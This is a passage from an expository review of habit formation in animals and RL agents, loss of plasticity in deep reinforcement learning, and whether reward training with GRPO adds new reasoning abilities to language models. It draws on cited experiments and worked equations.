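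A separate goal-directed system estimates what each action is worth, $Q_a$. In the original model it keeps track of different kinds of reward separately, so it can respond at once when one food loses its appeal. The rule that weighs the two systems uses two quantities. One, $g$, is the spread of the action values, which is large when it matters a great deal which action the animal takes. The other, $h$, is the spread of the habit strengths. In Collingwood's notation, the weight on habit, $w$, and the overall drive towards an action, $D_a$, are

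$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,w_g g - w_h h - w_0}}, \qquad D_a = w\,\beta_h H_a + (1-w)\,\beta_g Q_a$$

where $w_g$, $w_h$, $w_0$, $\beta_h$ and $\beta_g$ are constants. The probability of each action is then proportional to $e^{D_a}$.

Suppose a rat can press or rest, and it has never rested before. After devaluation, pressing is worth 0 and resting is worth 0.5. If the rat has been pressing nine times out of ten, $g$ is about 0.15. For illustration, let $w_g$, $w_h$ and both $\beta$s be 5, and let $w_0$ be −2, which tilts the balance towards the goal-directed system.

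| Unbroken presses in training | Habit strength | Weight on habit | Chance of pressing for spoiled food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 41% |
| 500 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 93% |

In this calculation, practice raises both the strength of the habit and the weight given to the habit. Schedules affect this weight through $g$. On an interval schedule, a rat that presses slowly earns nearly as much as one that presses quickly, so pressing rates differ little in value, $g$ is small, and the weight shifts towards habit.

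According to *Habits without values*, the simulations reproduced persistence after both devaluation and contingency degradation, as well as the effect of reinforcement schedules. They also reproduced perseveration, the tendency of people and animals to repeat their earlier choices even when the results give them no reason to. In one simulation Miller and colleagues describe, action A brought reward half the time and action B never did, until the reward probabilities were swapped after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed system soon valued B more, but the habit system kept favouring A until the agent had been choosing B consistently for some time.

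The habit system counts every action, including those the goal-directed system chose, so a deliberate choice can turn into a habit if the animal makes it often enough. This explains why habits are usually useful even though the habit system does not measure how useful an action is.

Reproducing known findings is modest evidence, because a model with several adjustable constants can fit many patterns. Collingwood looked for more direct signs of an action prediction error. She compared models on Greenstreet and colleagues' recordings of dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the rear of the mouse striatum. A model with action prediction errors described the signals better than one with reward prediction errors. She also found that a model that learns from repeated actions best described most participants in a human experiment on fast decisions. Both results depend on which alternative models she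 included.

The weighing rule is less certain than the idea of habit strength. In *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2024) explain conflicts between habits and goals without a separate arbiter. In sequential sampling models, support for each option builds up until one option reaches a threshold. In this model, habit and goal values both contribute to that support. An experiment that records only which action the agent chose may not distinguish this design from one with an arbiter.

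### Producing a habit in people

Habits are common in everyday human life but hard to produce in the laboratory. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, identified only one study that had produced them in people through long training, and two larger attempts to replicate it had failed. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* also found no increase in habitual responses with repetition. However, its participants reported that the practised actions felt more automatic, and this feeling was related to how often they made errors.

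Perhaps the training was too short. A few laboratory sessions are very little compared with years of driving home. The tests may also be too obvious, since a person told that a reward is now worthless can easily stop and think. Nebe and colleagues cite evidence that people can't overrule a habitual tendency when they respond within about 600 milliseconds, which suggests that slow tests give them time to do so.

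Some studies use other signs of habit. In *Action sequence learning, habits, and automaticity in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, participants practised sequences of movements on a phone app until they could perform them quickly, uniformly and with little effort. Speed, uniformity and ease are signs of skill, and a skilled action isn't a habit unless it also persists after its outcome is devalued.

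Repetition and value normally rise together because people choose better options more often. Nebe and colleagues separated the two in a registered report, a study whose plan reviewers assess before data collection. In one new task, the researchers varied the options' value and, independently, how often participants chose them. A second task had no external reward, and instructions determined how often participants made each choice. Both tasks used time pressure and several days of training, followed by a test phase, which was unrewarded in the first task.

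Choosing an option more often during training strengthened habitual behaviour at test. The paper concludes that habits may arise without external reinforcement, as the repetition account predicts. However, repeatedly choosing an option may make people like it more, in which case repetition would work by changing the option's value, even without a reward from the experimenter. It is also unclear how a preference for familiar choices relates to persistence after devaluation, since a task with no reward has no outcome to devalue.

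The researchers also gave the same participants four established tests: two devaluation tasks, a contingency degradation task, and a task that measures model-free learning. They found no evidence that the measures overlapped with one another or were associated with the habits people reported in daily life. If all these tasks measured a single underlying tendency, people who scored high on one should have tended to score high on the others. A finding about "habit" from one task therefore may not hold for another.

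Repetition does seem to help predict behaviour at home. Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2021), in *Theory-Based Habit Modeling for Enhancing Behavior Prediction*, attached motion sensors to people's toothbrushes while encouraging them to brush twice a day for about three weeks. They calculated habit strength from the record of brushing with this equation:

$$HS_{t+1} = HS_t - d\,HS_t + k\,(1 - HS_t)\,\text{Beh}_t\,\text{Cue}_t$$

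$\text{Beh}_t$ is 1 if the person brushed and $\text{Cue}_t$ is 1 if the usual context was present. The gain $k$ and the decay $d$ are separate because people appear to build habits faster than they lose them. With a gain of 0.1 and a decay of 0.02, the habit strength of someone who never misses a session would level off at 0.83.

Habit strength calculated this way predicted brushing better than people's own ratings of their habit in two studies, one of 40 people and one of 79. In the larger study, it also predicted brushing better than a simple count of past brushing. These results support using the equation to forecast behavior, but neither study tested whether participants would keep brushing if they no longer valued clean teeth.

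### Devaluation in an artificial agent

A purely model-free agent, like the one in the corridor, has habits from the start, so a devaluation test can't show that practice turned an action into a habit. The same is true of any trained network with fixed weights if its observations and memory contain no information about the current reward. Such a network will keep acting as it did before the reward was devalued until someone retrains it, however long it trained.

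Counting the updates an agent needs to change its behaviour doesn't fix the devaluation test, because the count depends on the step size and on how often the agent tries other actions. The count also measures relearning, which the test is supposed to exclude.

Planning inside the network isn't sufficient either. The Sokoban agent plans routes for its boxes, but it has no input for what a box on a target is worth. If the researchers made solved puzzles worthless, the agent would presumably keep planning how to solve them.

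The test becomes informative when news about the outcome can reach the agent's choice without retraining. One way is to give the agent a model whose reward estimates it can update separately. Another is to tell it the goal. Imagine that the corridor has a sign showing what the door is currently worth, and that the agent has trained with the sign at both 1 and 0. If it once stopped for a 0 but walks to the door regardless after another million episodes, most of them with the sign at 1, its response has become less sensitive to the outcome. Training must include both values of the sign. Otherwise the agent may simply never have learned to read it. (Language models also get their goals as input, so asking one to drop a favourite phrase is a rough version of the same test for a verbal habit.)

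Running both rat tests can show what an agent has stored. If the agent learns, while away from square 3, that the door is worthless, it can stop going right if it has either a full model or a successor representation. If it learns instead that a wall blocks the way from square 4, it can stop only if it has a full model, because a successor representation adjusts slowly, as with the blocked passage in the maze. An agent with only stored action values still goes right in both cases.

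### Habits and goals in one network

*Habits and Goals in Synergy* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent whose habitual and goal-directed control share most of their components. A single policy network turns an internal variable $z$, a pair of numbers the researchers call an "intention", into movements of a simulated robot. In habitual mode, the agent draws both numbers from a fixed bell curve centred on 0, which contains no information about any goal. In goal-directed mode, it searches for values of $z$ that it predicts will lead to a desired observation.

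The framework is variational, which means that it approximates a probability distribution by adjusting a simpler one. The habitual distribution is the prior, what the agent would do knowing nothing about the goal, and the goal-directed one is the posterior, which takes the goal into account. Training minimises a quantity called free energy, together with an ordinary reinforcement learning loss:

$$\text{free energy} = \text{prediction error} + D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big)$$

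The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the posterior $q$ is from the prior $p$. If $q$ is a bell curve of the same width as $p$ but shifted by $\mu$, the divergence is $\mu^2/2$ for each number, so a shift of 1 gives 0.5 and a shift of 2 gives 2. The agent therefore departs from its habitual intentions only as far as the improvement in its predictions outweighs the added divergence. Keeping the two distributions close also allows each mode to use motor skills that the other has developed. Han and colleagues report that the agent could pursue goals without extra training for them.

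Here "habitual" means fast behaviour that the agent learned for reward, as in the account by Daw and colleagues. Habitual mode receives no information about the goal, so it would fail a devaluation test. Goal-directed mode could pass if the experimenter changed the desired observation. But the design doesn't explain how practice moves control from one mode to the other. The agent learns habitual behaviour before it plans towards goals, which is the reverse of the order seen in the rats.

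### Why an agent might be better off with habits

Lucy Lai and Samuel Gershman's theory of policy compression offers a reason for habits to form. A policy that reacts differently to every situation takes a lot of memory. The theory measures this cost by the mutual information between situations and actions, that is, by how much knowing the situation tells an observer about what the agent will do:

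$$I(S;A) = \sum_s P(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{P(a)}$$

$P(a)$ is how often the agent takes action $a$ overall. The inner sum is another Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the agent's action probabilities in one situation differ from its overall ones.

On the shortest route through the corridor, the agent goes left twice and right four times. A policy that always takes this route uses 0.92 bits of information, although a picture drawn at random from 800 could carry 9.6 bits. An agent that always went right would use zero bits, but it would never fetch the key.

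If an agent maximises its expected reward under a limit on this cost, the best policy has the form

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto P(a)\,e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

where a tighter limit makes $\beta$ smaller. On square 3 without the key, going left is worth 0.59 and going right 0.478, but the agent goes right twice as often overall. Taking those values and frequencies as fixed, it would choose left 61% of the time with $\beta$ at 10 and only 36% with $\beta$ at 1. With little capacity, it does what it usually does.

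Suppose the door then becomes worthless, so both actions have a value of 0. Under the formula, the agent still goes right two times out of three until its overall frequencies change. This resembles habit strength in the repetition account, except that here the bias towards common actions has a purpose, because a policy close to the average takes less memory. The theory shows why habits could be worth having when memory is limited, but ordinary training imposes no such limit, so the theory doesn't imply that an ordinary agent will form them.

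Compression also favors merging situations into two groups, "key" and "no key", which are enough for perfect play. Choosing different actions for different wallpapers would make the agent's policy harder to compress without increasing its reward.

### A picture or a category?

The repetition account assigns a strength to each action in each situation, but it doesn't specify what counts as the same situation. Collingwood lists "What is a state?" among the open questions. The problem didn't arise in the toothbrushing studies because Zhang and colleagues assumed that people always brushed in the same context and set $\text{Cue}_t$ to 1 throughout.

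In the corridor, the strength of a habit depends heavily on what it attaches to. Suppose an agent has gone right from square 3 with the key 500 times, five times with each of the hundred wallpapers. At a learning rate of 0.01, a habit attached to "holding the key on square 3" would have a strength of 0.99, while a habit attached to each picture separately would have a strength of only 0.05 for every picture.

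A habit could also spread to new situations according to how similar they are. Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, built this into a simulated person controlled by a language model, with a habit controller, a goal-directed controller and an arbiter modelled on the one by Miller and colleagues. The agent compares its situation with stored cues and ignores any cue whose similarity $C$ is below a threshold $\kappa$. The others compete with the score

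$$p = \frac{C - \kappa}{1 - \kappa}\,H$$

With a similarity threshold of 0.6, a habit of strength 0.8 whose cue has a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.6. A full-strength habit whose cue has a similarity of 0.65 scores only 0.125, so the agent would pick the first about 83% of the time. The agent didn't learn these habits or their cues. The researchers compiled 571 everyday habits from earlier studies and gave each agent a selection. The system therefore shows how similarity can affect which habit an agent picks when it is designed to use similarity, but it doesn't show how a learned habit generalises.

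Learned responses can spread to new stimuli. The thirsty mice in the virtual corridors at first licked in response to a second leaf texture that had never brought them water. But they still wanted water, so they may have been guessing that the new texture would bring it rather than acting out of habit.

A transfer test would have to combine new situations with devaluation. The agent would need both a habit system and a way to learn that the door has become worthless. After the agent had practiced for a long time with the hundred wallpapers, researchers would check that it still fetched the key and opened the door with new ones. They would then devalue the door and put the agent on square 3 with the key, sometimes with a familiar wallpaper and sometimes with a new one. If it walked to the door only with familiar wallpapers, the habit would be tied to the specific pictures it saw in practice.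 If it walked there equally often with both, the trigger would be something the familiar and new pictures share.

That shared property might be the key or the agent's position on square 3. Pictures of a familiar wallpaper without the key would help to separate these two possibilities, as would tasks in which the key and door sometimes swap places. For a stronger test, after devaluation, researchers could place the agent on square 3 without the key and add the direction for "key" to its hidden activity. If the concept triggers the habit, the agent should set off for the worthless door without the key, and adding random directions of the same size should not have this effect.

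## Does long training make new concepts harder to learn?

Long training can leave a network less able to learn, depending on both the number of updates and the targets it is trained to match. In reinforcement learning, these targets keep changing as the value estimates and the policy change. A network may improve for a while under these conditions and then stop, even if it has all the data it needs.

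### Persistent actions and lost plasticity

Suppose researchers swap the key and the door after an agent has trained for a long time in the corridor. The key is now on square 5, but the agent keeps going left to look for it. This may be a habit that a few updates would remove. The agent may also never reach square 5, and so have no experience of the new layout to learn from. Or its network may have lost plasticity, the ability to learn something new, so that even good data no longer improves its choices.

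A researcher can test for lost plasticity by recording episodes in the new layout and training two networks on them, the old one and one with new random weights. *AltNet* (2025) defines a network as having lost plasticity if training improves its performance less effectively than it improves a fresh network's. Catastrophic forgetting is a different problem, in which a network loses old skills while it learns new ones.

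*Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* turns the idea into a measurement. The researchers draw a random target function $f$, train the network $g$ on it for a fixed number of steps, and measure the error that remains:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{f}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[(g_{\theta'}(x) - f(x))^2\big]$$

Here $\theta'$ stands for the weights after this training, so a higher $C$ means less capacity to learn. In one test, the researchers trained networks to fit 30 random targets in succession on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Small networks fitted the later targets worse than the earlier ones, but networks with about a million parameters fitted the later ones better. The researchers also took checkpoints from three kinds of Atari agents and trained each for 50,000 steps on random targets. In most games, later checkpoints fitted the targets modestly worse than earlier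 ones.

### Overfitting to early experience

Many agents store their experience in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly, so the first episodes can influence the network far more than later ones. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) use "primacy bias" to mean an agent's tendency to overfit its first experiences in a way that damages later learning.

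One experiment tested the effect of extreme early training on soft actor-critic agents that controlled a simulated four-legged robot. The normal agent made one update per step. Another agent collected 100 data points, made 100,000 updates on them, and only then began normal training. This second agent still hadn't recovered after almost a million further steps.

An agent that performs badly also collects poor data, which could explain a failure like this without any loss of plasticity. To check, the researchers trained an agent with nine updates per step, which performed badly, and gave all its stored experience to a copy with a newly initialized network. The copy improved rapidly and came close to the best possible performance, so the data were good enough to learn from and the problem was in the old network.

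Lyle found a related tendency to memorise and attributed it to the lack of structure in early value targets. In the corridor, the first targets depend heavily on the network's random starting estimates. A network that fits them closely learns to separate pictures for reasons unrelated to the key.

### Falling rank under repeated value updates

*Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) tracked the effective rank of the last hidden layer, defined as the smallest number of singular values that make up at least 99% of their sum. In Atari agents trained on fixed recordings, this layer had 512 units, but its effective rank often ended between 20 and 100. The agents generally played worse as the rank fell. In agents that collected their own data, more updates per step made the rank fall sooner.

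They traced the fall to bootstrapping, in which a network learns from targets that include its own earlier estimates. In a simplified model of $k$ rounds of such learning, the strength of each pattern in the value estimates depends on the matrix

$$M_k = I + S + S^2 + \cdots + S^{k-1}$$

where $S$ combines the discount factor, the agent's movements between situations, and the network's tendency to fit some patterns more easily than others. Suppose $S$ multiplies one pattern by 0.9 and another by 0.5. After one round, both have a strength of 1. After ten rounds, their strengths are 6.5 and 2.0, so the weaker pattern's share of the total has dropped from a half to less than a quarter. With hundreds of patterns, a few come to dominate and the effective rank falls.

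In a small grid world, the rank collapsed even when the network started every round with new random weights. It did not collapse when the network learned from complete returns instead of bootstrapping from its own estimates. Bootstrapping can therefore lower a network's rank even without a long training history.

A collapse also isn't always permanent. *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent in a sparse version of Pong that learned to play only after recovering from a collapse. The paper concludes that a sufficiently high rank seems necessary for progress but doesn't guarantee it.

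### Units that stop responding

Networks for reinforcement learning typically use units that output zero whenever their total input is negative. If a unit's total input becomes negative for every picture, small changes to its incoming weights make no difference to the error, so training stops changing those weights.

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, score each unit by dividing its average activity by the average for its layer:

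$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_x|h_k(x)|}$$

Here $h_i(x)$ is the activity of unit $i$ for input $x$, and $H$ is the number of units in the layer. A unit is dormant if its score is no higher than a threshold $\tau$. For example, if four units have average activities of 2, 1.9, 0.1 and 0, the layer's average is 1, so each unit's score equals its average activity. With $\tau = 0$ only the last unit is dormant, and with $\tau = 0.1$ the last two are.

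The share of dormant units rose steadily as the agents trained. To find out why, the researchers trained networks to classify photographs. The number of dormant units fell over time when the labels stayed fixed, but jumped each time the researchers shuffled them. Agents that learned from fixed recordings also developed dormant units, unless the researchers replaced their value targets with fixed random ones. Changing targets therefore seem to contribute more to dormancy than changing data does.

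Dormant units rarely became active again, and removing them didn't affect play. But the networks that contained them were worse at learning. The researchers trained a fresh network and an agent with many dormant units to copy the outputs of a good player. The fresh network kept improving, while the agent's network got worse. This is direct evidence of lost plasticity, but it doesn't prove that the dormant units caused it, because the two networks differed in other ways too.

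### Growing weights

A network's weights often grow during training, which can make the network slower to change. An update of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by 10%, but a weight of 10 by only 0.1%.

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks for much longer than usual. In one experiment, each task was to distinguish two new classes of photographs, such as cats and houses. Networks classified up to 88% of the test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a network without hidden layers, and sometimes worse. An earlier version of the work, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, 2023), reports a fall from 89% to 77%. The tasks did not get harder, so the networks had become worse at learning. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether a network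 can learn new categories, although it did not involve reinforcement learning.

The researchers also trained a simulated ant to walk, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. Average performance rose for about three million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant was failing in every episode, although the task had never changed. Most of the network's units had become dormant, its rank had dropped markedly, and its weights had grown steadily. Because all three changes occurred in the same network, the experiment can't show which of them caused the collapse.

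### One cause or several?

Prakash, He and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, argue that these changes are different signs of one problem. Their theory concerns the curvature of the error, which measures how quickly its slope changes as the weights move in a given direction. In a simplified network, each part of the error belongs to a direction with curvature $\lambda$, and after $K$ updates the fraction that remains is

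$$(1-\eta\lambda)^K$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $K = 100$, a curvature of 1 leaves less than 0.003% of that part of the error, while a curvature of 0.001 leaves 99%. If most directions have become flat by the time a new task begins, the network can't learn it in the time available. Prakash and colleagues call this flattening "spectral collapse".

In the experiments, flattening came before the failures, and networks that kept more curved directions learned new tasks better. Remedies designed for different problems, such as dormant units or large weights, also prevented the flattening, which makes a common mechanism plausible. However, the theory describes a network whose responses to its inputs are partly frozen, and only one of the four benchmarks involved reinforcement learning.

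Other recent papers disagree about how well researchers understand the causes of plasticity loss. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) claims to offer a unified theory with two causal mechanisms. It stresses that each round of learning starts from the weights left by the previous one. *AltNet* describes the precise cause as unknown. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, also think nobody has clearly identified the mechanisms. They found that in PPO the amount of randomness in the agent's actions significantly affects how much plasticity the agent loses, so a full explanation may have to include how the agent explores.

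### What the remedies keep

Nikishin and colleagues periodically gave some or all of an agent's layers new random weights but kept the replay buffer. They reset the last of five layers in one Atari agent, the last three of seven in an agent that controlled simulated bodies from images, and the whole network in soft actor-critic agents. With resets, the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results, rose from 0.380 to 0.478 on 26 Atari games. For soft actor-critic it rose from 501 to 656, although the confidence intervals overlapped.

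Performance dropped at each reset but soon recovered, and in one running task it did so within a few thousand steps. Recovery was fast because the agent kept its buffer of stored experience. Emptying the buffer at each reset greatly hurt performance. Resets helped most when the agent made many updates per step.

Sokar and colleagues' method, ReDo, replaces only dormant units, giving them new incoming weights and setting their outgoing weights to zero. If a unit was completely silent, this leaves the network's output unchanged. On 17 Atari games, with four times the usual number of updates, ReDo did better than resetting a layer or penalising large weights.

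Dohare and colleagues' continual backpropagation also replaces units, but it chooses them by their contribution to the next layer:

$$u_i \leftarrow 0.99\,u_i + 0.01\,|h_i|\sum_k |w_{ik}|$$

Here $h_i$ is the unit's activity and $w_{ik}$ are its outgoing weights. A new unit starts with outgoing weights of zero, so the algorithm protects it from replacement for a set number of updates. In one 512-unit layer, the algorithm replaced about one unit every 200 updates.

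Other remedies act throughout training. L2 regularisation pulls all weights towards zero, and layer normalisation keeps a layer's activity within a stable range. Initial feature regularisation (InFeR), from *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, adds extra outputs to the network and trains them to match scaled-up versions of their starting values.

| Remedy | What remains of the old representation | Effect on performance |
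|---|---|---|
| Reset the whole network | Nothing, but the replay buffer remains | A sudden drop, then usually a fast recovery |
| Reset the last layers | The earlier layers | A sudden drop, then usually a fast recovery |
| ReDo | All the active units | Little or no immediate change |
| Continual backpropagation | All but the least useful units | Little or no immediate change |
| L2 regularisation | Everything at first, but weights shrink unless training maintains them | No sudden drop, but the ant's weights became too small for it to commit to good behaviour |
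| InFeR | Whatever training has built, with limits on how far it can move from the start | No sudden drop, but slower progress in some games |

In tests by Prakash and colleagues, no widely used remedy worked on all four benchmarks. L2 regularisation failed on the sequence of two-class photograph tasks, and continual backpropagation failed when the number of classes kept growing. Dohare and colleagues had earlier found that each of these two methods worked on the problem where it failed in these tests, so the details of the network and its tuning may matter a great deal. Layer normalisation combined with L2 failed only on handwritten digits with scrambled pixels. Prakash and colleagues' own method, which combines L2 with a bonus for high effective rank, succeeded on all four.

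### Do old categories block new ones?

An old network could be slow to learn a new concept because it groups situations in the wrong way or because it has trouble learning anything. Two new tasks in the corridor would help separate these explanations. In the first, the key and door have swapped places, so the agent can keep the groups "key" and "no key" and only has to reverse its moves. In the second, they swap places only when the wallpaper is striped, so the agent also has to distinguish stripes from other patterns. If an old network learned the first task as fast as a fresh one but the second more slowly, its old groups would probably be the obstacle. If it learned both more slowly, it would have a more general problem with learning.

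The existing experiments measure scores, errors and activity rather than named concepts, so they provide only indirect evidence. In some of them, old categories helped the network learn new ones. When Dohare and colleagues added classes of photographs five at a time, the network that had already learned the earlier classes at first did better than one trained from scratch. It fell behind only after 40 classes, and by 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower.

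ReDo's success also suggests that old categories aren't the main obstacle, since it keeps every active unit and still improves learning. Replacing the most active units instead made performance collapse. The agents needed what those units represented but lacked other responsive units for learning more.

The results of partial resets are harder to interpret. In the Atari agent, resetting only the last layer worked best, which suggests that the earlier layers still contained useful features. But errors reach those layers through the last layer's weights, so new weights there can also change how the earlier layers learn. In the two-class photograph tasks, Dohare and colleagues cleared the weights into the output units before every new task, and the networks still lost plasticity, so the problem in that case must have been in earlier layers.

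A full reset can't show whether old categories block new ones or the agent has lost its ability to learn, because it removes the old categories and restores that ability at the same time. The robot agent that made 100,000 updates on 100 data points may be the best candidate for the first explanation, since it could have learned groupings that fit only those points. But the same updates could also have made its units inactive or enlarged its weights, so its low scores fit both explanations.

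## Does reinforcement learning give language models new concepts?

Most of the agents described so far started with random weights, so any concepts they had came from their task. A language model already has many concepts when reinforcement learning starts, because it has learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Researchers call the model at this point the base model. When the model answers a question during reinforcement learning, the situation is the text so far, each token it writes is an action, and it usually gets one reward for the whole answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the final answer to a maths problem or runs tests on code, and typically gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

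Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the training depends on this head start, because a model without it would almost never find a reward among so many possible answers. They think the head start may also confine the model, since answers unlike anything the base model would write are mostly nonsense and earn no reward. It is therefore unclear whether reward adds concepts or only changes how often the model uses the ones it has.

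### Group-relative policy optimisation

The standard algorithm for this kind of training is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), according to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026). It repeats four steps:

1. The current policy writes a group of answers to the same question, for example eight.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward $r_i$.
3. The program compares each reward with the rest of the group to get the answer's advantage, $A_i$.
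4. The program adjusts the weights so that tokens in answers with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens in the others become less probable.

The advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. The group's average replaces the separate value network that PPO uses. If one answer in eight is right, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. If four are right, the advantages are 1 and −1, so a rare success has a stronger effect than a common one. Every token in an answer shares the same advantage, so a pointless remark in a correct answer gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem.

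GRPO also limits how far one update can go. If $\rho$ is a token's new probability divided by its old one, the algorithm maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising the probability of a token in a good answer by more than 20% does not increase the objective any further. Many versions also penalize moving away from a reference policy, usually the starting model.

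When all the answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question provides no training signal. Suppose the base model answers a question correctly in 1% of attempts. A group of eight answers then contains no correct answer 92% of the time ($0.99^8$), so it takes about 13 groups, on average, to get one that provides a signal. Yet 256 attempts would include at least one correct answer 92% of the time ($1 - 0.99^{256}$). A model can therefore be able to solve a question when a test allows many attempts, but rarely get a signal from it in training. This is another case of sparse reward, although updates from other questions can help because they change the same weights.

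### One attempt or 256

Yue and colleagues compared base and trained models by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. To estimate it for one problem, they took $n$ answers, counted the $c$ correct ones, and calculated

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

which is the chance that a random selection of $k$ of those answers includes a correct one. They applied it to maths models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and also to models for programming and for problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew.

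In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
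| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The single-attempt score on new problems nearly tripled, while the share of problems solvable in 256 attempts fell by five percentage points. Five other algorithms gave similar results after comparable training. The same base model solved 23 of 30 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. A version of it from a different training project solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven.

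Yue and colleagues also measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's answers. The answers resembled ones the base model was likely to write, which suggests that training favored answers the base model could already produce instead of creating new ones. This test used only two problems, with 16 answers from each model. By contrast, a model trained through distillation, which means learning to copy a stronger model's reasoning, outperformed its base model at every number of attempts. Distillation supplies solutions that the model might never have produced by itself, whereas GRPO can reinforce only what the model writes during training.

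One possible reason that training makes solvable problems unsolvable is that the model groups problems too broadly. If method A solves 90% of the training problems, method B solves the other 10%, and the model can't tell the two kinds apart, reward will favour A on all of them. The model will then stop using B and fail on the problems that need it. A model with a concept of "problem that needs B" could keep both methods.

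### Longer and more varied training

In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues argue that reward can add abilities if training is long enough, especially in areas where the base model is weak. Wu, Xuan and colleagues tested the models from that project in *The Invisible Leash?* (2025). Four of these researchers had also worked on *ProRL*. They gave each model up to 8,192 attempts per maths problem and up to 16,384 for some puzzles, then counted the problems it solved at least once.

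| Trained model | Solved before and after | Solved only after training | Solved only before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Phi-4 reasoning plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2 1B (maths only, 256 attempts) | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained. Chance accounts for some of these changes. If a model solves a problem once in $n$ attempts on average, it will solve it in only 63% of tests with $n$ attempts. Testing the same model twice would make 23% of such problems look gained and another 23% look lost. But chance is equally likely to produce a gain or a loss, so it can't easily explain 175 losses against 48 gains.

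Some gains looked more solid, because the first ProRL model stayed ahead of the base model at the largest number of attempts tested. This happened on three kinds of puzzle, including colouring graphs with 20 points. On another set of hard graph-colouring problems, the ProRL model solved 96% at the first attempt and the base model solved 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, the ProRL model led by 28% to 4% with one attempt, but the base model led by 40% to 30% with 1,024. The base model in these comparisons had already learned from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model trained with reinforcement learning, so it wasn't a plain text predictor.

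*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar 1.5B model from NVIDIA, trained on about 136,000 problems in maths, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. Scores rose by 14.7% in maths and 54.8% in logic puzzles. Part of the puzzle gain came from formatting, since the starting model had failed even simple arithmetic because it put its answers in the wrong kind of brackets. On some of the harder puzzles the model often made no meaningful progress, which the paper attributes to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge. The scores are averages, so they don't show whether the starting model could have solved the same puzzles with more attempts.

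Larger groups of answers are another way to find rare successes. *BroRL* (2025) continued training from the point where ProRL had stopped improving, with 512 answers per question instead of 16. For a problem with a 1% success rate, this reduces the share of groups without any success from 85% to 0.6%. The average maths score rose from 61.69 to 62.85, compared with 62.02 when training continued with groups of 16. The difference is real but small for 32 times as many answers per question, and it is again a difference in average scores.

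*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that ordinary RLVR tends to stay within the base model's limits, because the model never produces a correct answer to reinforce on problems beyond them. It argues that training needs some outside structure before reward can teach the model to solve those problems, and its title names a curriculum as the remedy. It counts training as successful only if the trained model can solve problems that the base model couldn't solve with the same large number of attempts.

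All the models in these comparisons are small by 2026 standards. The largest models train on more tasks for longer, so their balance of gains and losses may differ.

### Do many attempts measure concepts?

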